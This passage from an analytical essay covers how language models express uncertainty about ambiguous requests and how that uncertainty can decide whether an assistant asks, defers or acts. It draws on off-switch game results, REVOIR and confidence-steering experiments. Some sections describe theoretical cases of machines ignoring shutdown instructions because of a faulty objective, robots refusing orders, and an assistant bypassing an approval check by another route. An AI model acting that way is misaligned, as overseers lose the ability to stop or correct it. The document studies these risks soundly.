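With five estimates, all three models gave fewer extreme answers, an apparent improvement in calibration, but the two small models also responded much less to the evidence. A sentence that should have raised the probability lowered it 34% of the time for Qwen3-8B, up from 14% with a single estimate, and 41% of the time for OLMo-2-7B, up from 17%. With a single estimate, these models had often given the same number before and after seeing the sentence, whereas the average of five estimates tended to drift slightly up or down. The stronger model, gpt-6.1-sol, retained most of its response to the evidence and did not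 make these errors more often.

In this test, we know which way the evidence should move the model's estimate but not how far, so a model that moved by 23 points instead of 25 may have become more or less accurate. Also, the five estimates are all guesses about one probability, whereas verbalized sampling usually lists different answers, so the results might not carry over to a weighted list of readings.

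Jhang also changed how the prompt introduced the new sentence, from something the model had "learned" to something that "someone said". The three main models then moved 2.0 to 5.4 points less, which is sensible because hearsay deserves less weight. But they also moved in the wrong direction more often. OLMo-2-7B, for example, did so in 22% of cases instead of 16%. It is hard to see why doubting an anonymous source about an ordinary claim should reverse the direction of the change.

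### How much of the spread comes from the prompt

When a prompt requires five different answers, the model will give five even if it is sure of one. If a program counts them equally, their entropy is $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, whether the question is about the capital of France or the birth year of a minor painter. Semantic entropy calculated from such a list would reflect the instruction rather than the model's uncertainty. Asking only for answers with probabilities below 0.10 has a stronger effect, because a complete distribution that meets this limit needs at least eleven answers and has an entropy above 2.3 nats, whatever the question. A model that is 97% sure of one answer can't report that confidence without disobeying the prompt.

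The format can affect the spread even when the prompt doesn't ask for variety. In a small experiment with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, Jhang asked for five probability estimates with and without weights. Removing the weights from the prompt halved the spread even though the scenes and evidence were the same, so at most one of the two spreads can measure the model's real uncertainty.

Some evidence also suggests that the contents of a written distribution reflect knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' SimpleQA results, when the right answer was among the five candidates, it had the highest verbalized probability about 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But in plain lists that included the right answer, it came first about 71% of the time, so the order of a list is nearly as informative as the probabilities.

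The weights do better in Jhang's data, where the highest-weighted estimate moved most in the correct direction in 14 of the 15 model setups, followed by the weighted average and then the unweighted average. With gpt-oss-120b, the unweighted average moved 5.9 points less than a single estimate, the weighted average 2.3 points less, and the highest-weighted estimate 1.7 points more. Jhang thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, but the pattern is too consistent for the weights to be arbitrary.

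I read this evidence as showing that written distributions contain information about which answers are more likely, but that their width depends heavily on the prompt. Comparing questions under one fixed prompt avoids part of the problem. If the prompt widens every distribution by a similar amount, the questions with the widest distributions may still be those the model answers least reliably. AUROC can test this because it uses only the order of the scores.

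Anyone who needs the actual numbers has to correct them against known answers collected with the same prompt. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted to token probabilities after one prompt did not work for another. Correcting the weights given to different readings of a request would require records of what users turned out to want, but these calibration studies used factual questions, mazes and image captions.

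## Using the spread to decide when to ask or defer

An assistant told to "delete the old log files" can delete the files that fit the most likely reading, ask the user which files to delete, or leave the server unchanged. Asking, abstaining, and waiting for approval are all forms of deferring, and each takes some of the user's time. Weighted readings help with this decision only if they show when deferring is worth that time.

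### What deferring is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a simple version of this decision in *The Off-Switch Game*. A machine is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$. The person knows $U$, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. It has three options:

- It acts at once, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average.
- It switches itself off, which is worth 0.
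- It proposes the action and waits. A rational person allows the action if $U$ is positive and otherwise switches the machine off, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$.

Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0. The averages keep this order, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

and waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options.

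*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that might book an expensive hotel. Suppose the hotel's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant proposes it first, the user accepts 60% of the time, with an average value of 30, so proposing is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding a 40% chance of an average loss of 20. If the value instead lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5.

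The gain disappears when the machine's distribution over $U$ lies entirely on one side of zero. A hotel worth 10 to 110 is as uncertain in value as one worth −40 to 60, but the user would always accept the first, so there is no reason to ask. A wide spread therefore justifies deferring only if it includes outcomes that would change the decision.

The inequality also assumes that the person's reply is reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Neth calculates that in the hotel example, with values from −10 to 90, booking without asking becomes better if the user gives the wrong reply more than about 1.2% of the time. By the same calculation, the limit is about 31% with values from −40 to 60. A machine that is already fairly confident therefore has little reason to defer to someone who makes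 occasional mistakes.

### When the belief leaves out the true intent

A machine can also be confident because the possible preferences built into its model leave out what the person wants. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied robots that infer a person's preferences from orders and then take the action that best fits their estimate. They proved that such a robot can't follow an order unless the order would be the best action under some set of preferences its model includes.

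Suppose a robot assumes that only speed and cost matter, and that three routes score −1, 0 and 1 on both. However the robot weighs speed against cost, the route that scores 0 is never the single best choice. If a person tells the robot to take that route because it is the safest, the robot won't obey, since its model doesn't include safety. In simulations, leaving out features that mattered made robots less obedient than they should have been, while adding irrelevant features made them more obedient.

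*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an error in the machine's objective can have the same effect. In one of its games, a programming mistake reverses a sign in the machine's reward function 10% of the time. In half of those cases, carrying on loses the person 50 points, but the machine calculates that carrying on is best whatever the person might want, so an instruction to shut down gives it no reason to stop. These cases lower the average result by 2.5 points. Since the best possible outcome is only 2 points, the person can expect to lose points whatever strategy they use.

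Neither result contradicts the off-switch inequality, which assumes that the machine's belief about $U$ is correct. For an ambiguous request, this means the list of readings has to include the right one, or at least leave some probability for a meaning that isn't listed.

### Working out the log-file request

Suppose that deleting the right files is worth 1 point, deleting the wrong ones costs 4, and a question that fully settles the user's meaning costs 0.2. If the leading reading has probability $p$, acting on it is worth

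$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

on average. Asking leads to the right deletion every time, so it is worth $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Asking is better when $5p - 4 < 0.8$, which means when $p$ is below 0.96.

More generally, if success is worth $g$, a mistake costs $l$ and a question costs $c$, asking is better when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{g+l}$$

If the server has good backups and a wrong deletion loses only 1 point, the threshold falls to 0.90. If a wrong deletion loses 99 points, the threshold rises to 0.998. The entropy of the readings is the same in all three cases, so no single entropy threshold can be right for all of them.

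Suppose the model writes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three readings. When someone gives it the request alone 50 times, it chooses the logs more than 30 days old in 49 of the runs, a sampled frequency of 0.98. The table shows what each number implies.

| Probability of the leading reading | Value of acting | Value of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (written) | −1.0 | 0.8 | Ask |
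| 0.98 (sampled) | 0.9 | 0.8 | Act |

Both numbers could be wrong, because the prompt may have made the written probabilities too even and preference tuning may have made the samples too alike. If 0.6 is correct, acting is 1.8 points worse than asking, whereas if 0.98 is correct, asking is only 0.1 points worse than acting. Assuming one of the two is right, asking is better if there is more than about a 5% chance that it is the written 0.6.

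A high threshold like this also requires very accurate probabilities. In Wang, Ma and Liu's tests on open-ended factual questions, the lowest calibration error from prompting alone was 0.09, more than twice the distance from 0.96 to 1. More sampling doesn't solve the problem, because it would take 74 identical answers in a row to be 95% confident that the model gives that answer more than 96% of the time, and even those would give no evidence of what the user meant.

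A missing reading can also reverse the decision. Suppose the model lists only two readings, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. Acting appears to be worth 0.85, slightly more than asking. But if there is a 20% chance that the user meant neither, the leading reading's probability falls to 0.776, and acting is worth −0.12.

The type of question matters too. Asking "Shall I delete the logs more than 30 days old?" is like proposing an action in the off-switch game. With the written probabilities, the user says yes 60% of the time. After a no, the other two readings have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so acting on the more likely one would be worth −0.25, which is worse than doing nothing. The proposal is therefore worth 0.6 minus 0.2 for asking, or 0.4. If the assistant can follow a no with a question that identifies the right reading, the value rises to 0.72, still less than the 0.8 from asking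 that question first.

### REVOIR

REVOIR, a system that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced in September 2026, makes this kind of calculation using numbers from a language model. It estimates the *value of information*, which is how much better the outcome should be if the assistant learns something before acting. To answer ambiguous questions, it works as follows:

1. The model lists five readings of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. A program divides each score by the total to get a weight.
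2. The model drafts an answer and scores how well it would serve a user who meant each reading. The weighted average of these scores is the value of answering now.
3. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each reading in mind, rescores the readings and drafts a new answer.
4. The program asks the best question if its expected score, after subtracting the cost of the messages, is higher than the value of answering now. Otherwise it gives the answer.

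Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit, after which the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. In an appendix, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues extend the off-switch inequality to any fixed set of actions. If the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule and can choose a different action after each reply, then learning the reply can't lower the expected reward, before subtracting the penalty for asking.

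#### Ambiguous questions

CondAmbigQA is a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous search questions, with an answer for each possible meaning of a question. GPT-4o-mini played the user and also graded the answers from 0 to 1. The assistant's first answer was final in one version of the test, while in the other the user could reject an answer and explain what the question meant.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. It also includes a version of REVOIR that maximizes *information gain*, the expected drop in entropy, instead of answer quality. The entropy threshold method uses the same weighted readings but keeps asking until the weights are concentrated enough. ReAct is a common prompt in which the model writes a short thought and then decides whether to ask or answer. Clarifications include both the assistant's questions and the user's corrections.

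| Method | Questions, first answer final | Correctness | Clarifications, corrections allowed | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, shortest word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, longest word limits | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, shortest limits | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, longest limits | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
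| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Answer without asking | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

The entropy threshold asked twice as many questions as REVOIR with the shortest limits, and more than five times as many clarifications when users could make corrections. Its answers were also slightly worse. The extra questions are partly by design, because the threshold method ignores the effort messages take. The information-gain version does account for this effort, and with the shortest limits it asked about as many questions as REVOIR when the first answer was final. With longer limits it kept asking even though its answers barely improved, since a question can reduce uncertainty without changing the answer.

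REVOIR mostly reduces effort rather than improving correctness. With the shortest limits, ReAct matched or slightly beat REVOIR's correctness but needed about twice as many clarifications. The scores also fall in a narrow range, and even a model that paraphrased the reference answer scored only 0.619.

When users could make corrections, REVOIR often answered first and waited to see whether the user objected. With the longest limits, this lowered the total number of clarifications from 5.6 to 3.9, but with the shortest limits the total rose from 1.9 to 2.2. Waiting for a correction is reasonable when a mistake wastes a few seconds of reading, but not when it deletes files.

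The simulated users were also stricter than real people. Human annotators agreed with them on 72 of 89 answers, but would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated users rejected.

#### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the model asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers did not steadily improve. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models spend the extra reasoning on writing a better answer instead of considering whether a question would help. This fits the results, although they didn't test it directly.

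Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead handled ambiguity by giving several answers. For example, when the researchers asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The grading favored this strategy because it didn't penalize length, but a short list of answers can be more convenient than a question. An assistant can't do the same with the log files, because deleting every file that fits any of the readings would delete too much.

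#### Household tasks

ADAPT tests an assistant that makes breakfast in a simulated kitchen for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of relevant preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

For people whose preferences had not appeared in its examples, the best version of REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of preferences with about two questions. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 42.9% with 9.5 questions, and one that always asked satisfied 50.8% with 22. A model that never asked satisfied 28.6%, and one that knew all the preferences in advance satisfied 65.5%. The comparison isn't exact, because REVOIR asked all its questions before starting to cook, while the other methods could ask along the way.

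#### How much the weights matter

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't test whether the weights match how often users mean each reading, or whether REVOIR would do worse if it gave every reading equal weight. The results therefore support the system as a whole but don't show how much the weights contribute.

The ADAPT appendix suggests that the way REVOIR represents its belief strongly affects how many preferences it satisfies. The *joint* version assigns relative weights to six complete sets of preferences, while the *factored* version gives each of 16 individual preferences its own probability. Without example profiles, the joint version satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct, while the factored version satisfied 49% to 52%. With examples, the joint version reached 48% to 50%. Both versions used the same model and rule for asking, but they used different hypotheses, so the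 difference isn't due only to how the hypotheses were weighted.

The method of converting scores to weights can by itself determine whether the assistant asks or acts. On CondAmbigQA, the program divides each score by the total, so scores of 10 and 5 become weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The joint version on ADAPT uses a softmax, which at its usual setting would turn the same scores into 0.993 and 0.007. With a threshold of 0.96, the assistant would ask about the log files if the program divided by the total, but delete them if it used the softmax. Dividing by the total also makes high weights very rare. If the leading reading scores 10, the other four scores must total less than 0.42 for its weight to exceed 0.96.

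Entropy thresholds are no more stable. The researchers tuned the threshold for each model on a scale from 0 (equal weights) to 1 (certainty). For Llama-3.1-70B, the best threshold was 0.25 when the first answer was final and 0.85 when users could correct it.

REVOIR also has trouble with missing readings. It estimates the value of a question by simulating users who intend one of the listed readings, so an unlisted reading adds nothing to the estimate. The model can revise its list after each real reply, but only if the program asks a question.

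### A model that acts on its own confidence

In REVOIR, the language model writes the readings, scores and simulated replies, but an ordinary program decides whether to ask. Its results therefore don't show that a model uses its own uncertainty to make decisions.

A model may ask questions without using its uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns from rewards when to act and when to ask, without any built-in uncertainty about what the person wants. A language model could similarly learn to ask before every deletion, even when the request is clear.

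In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability of the option it chose. They then adjusted these probabilities to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the main questions right.

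Next, they asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the earlier round predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other factor they measured. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

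This implicit threshold is gradual. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o would still abstain about 27% of the time at 97% confidence and answer about 27% of the time at 57%. It also made limited use of the available information when choosing which questions to answer. Its accuracy on those questions was 69.1%, only about five points higher than before. On the separate set of questions, the adjusted confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a program that answered the same number of questions, but chose those with the highest confidence, would get roughly 94% right.

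#### Changing the confidence

A correlation doesn't show that confidence causes abstention, so Kumaran and colleagues intervened in another model, Gemma 3 27B, using *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a network's internal activity while it runs. To find the pattern, they averaged the activity on 25 questions where the model was confident and on 25 where it was not, then subtracted one average from the other. They used only questions the model had answered correctly.

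Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised that rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The steering didn't add to Gemma's knowledge. As Gemma answered more questions, its accuracy on the ones it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifting probability between the real options and abstaining, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This analysis is less convincing than the change in behavior. Gemma chose whichever option was most probable, and the measure of shifted confidence included the probability of abstaining, so the measure was bound to be closely related to the model's choices. The steering pattern also came from questions where the model preferred answering to abstaining by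 a wide or narrow margin, so it may have directly changed the tendency to abstain, as well as any separate sense of confidence.

#### Giving the model a threshold

In a final experiment, the prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it also abstained more often than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%.

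According to the fitted formula, with the 96% threshold from the log-file example, GPT-4o would abstain about 94% of the time at 60% confidence, but also about 64% of the time at 98%, where it should answer. An instruction to ask below a certain probability may therefore change how often a model asks without making it follow the rule.

Gemma rarely abstained with the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions even without a stated threshold, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

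Written confidence ratings also improved predictions of when a model would abstain, in all four models. Each model gave its rating in a separate call, where it was shown its earlier answer and estimated how likely that answer was to be right. These ratings were worse than the adjusted token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A written rating can therefore reflect something that affects a model's decisions even when it is a poor guide to accuracy.

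#### Intent and prompted spread

These were all factual multiple-choice questions with one correct option, so the experiments don't show how models respond to uncertainty about what a user means. A model asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* could assign almost all its probability to Scarlett Johansson, who voiced it in the 2016 film, even though the user might mean the 1967 film. Abstaining is also easier than asking a useful question, which requires identifying the missing information.

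The experiments also didn't test probabilities from verbalized sampling or from a list of readings. Once written, these probabilities are part of the model's context, so they could influence its decision, but the model might also ignore them. One test would be to give a model the log-file request with its own list of readings, change the leading probability from 0.6 to 0.98, and see whether it asks less often. If it asked just as often, the probabilities would not be guiding its choice, even if they were well calibrated.

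### Rules applied by outside software

A program can apply a threshold exactly, whether or not the model would follow it. It can also use information the model doesn't act on, such as disagreement among repeated samples. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studied this approach for *escalation*, in which a program passes a question from a small model to a larger one. The program calculates the semantic entropy of ten answers from the small model and escalates when the entropy is high.

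One experiment tested entropy as a signal for escalating from the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the 12-billion-parameter version, using 250 mathematics problems from GSM8K. Entropy was good at detecting when the small model was wrong (AUROC 0.871), but less good at detecting when escalation would help (AUROC 0.734), because the larger model sometimes fails too. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, escalation could help little because neither model knew many of the answers.

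The same problem can arise with clarifying questions. If an assistant is unsure whether the company's rule for old logs is 30 or 90 days, asking the user helps only if they know the rule. A larger model could help with a difficult calculation, but it has no special knowledge of what this user wants.

Pishehvar and colleagues also found that a good score can be misleading. On artificial arithmetic problems, entropy detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. But a simple rule that counted the digits and operations in each problem scored 0.839 and 0.830 without running any model. On GSM8K, the number of steps in the reference solution scored only 0.649, so the samples added information there. A similar check for clarifying questions would test whether a model's spread predicts ambiguity better than simple features of the request, such as its length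 or the presence of a word like "old".

Escalating 56% of the GSM8K problems gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random and 48.4% for always using the larger model. However, if the larger model costs 12 times as much per answer, drawing ten samples per problem makes this policy cost about 39% more than always using the larger model. With five samples, the entropy was about as good at detecting mistakes, and the policy cost slightly less than always using the larger model.

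A threshold based on entropy still fails when all the samples agree on the same mistake. A program can avoid relying on the model's uncertainty by requiring approval for certain actions. In Carey's game, hard-coding the machine to obey an instruction to shut down raised the best average result from a loss to a gain of 0.9, even though its reward function was still wrong 10% of the time. For the log files, a program could similarly block every deletion until the user has confirmed a list of the affected files, though this takes some time even when the request is clear. Carey also found that the loss returned when the machine could reach its goal without going through the step where the person could stop it. A check on the delete command would fail in the same way if the assistant could run a script that overwrote the files.
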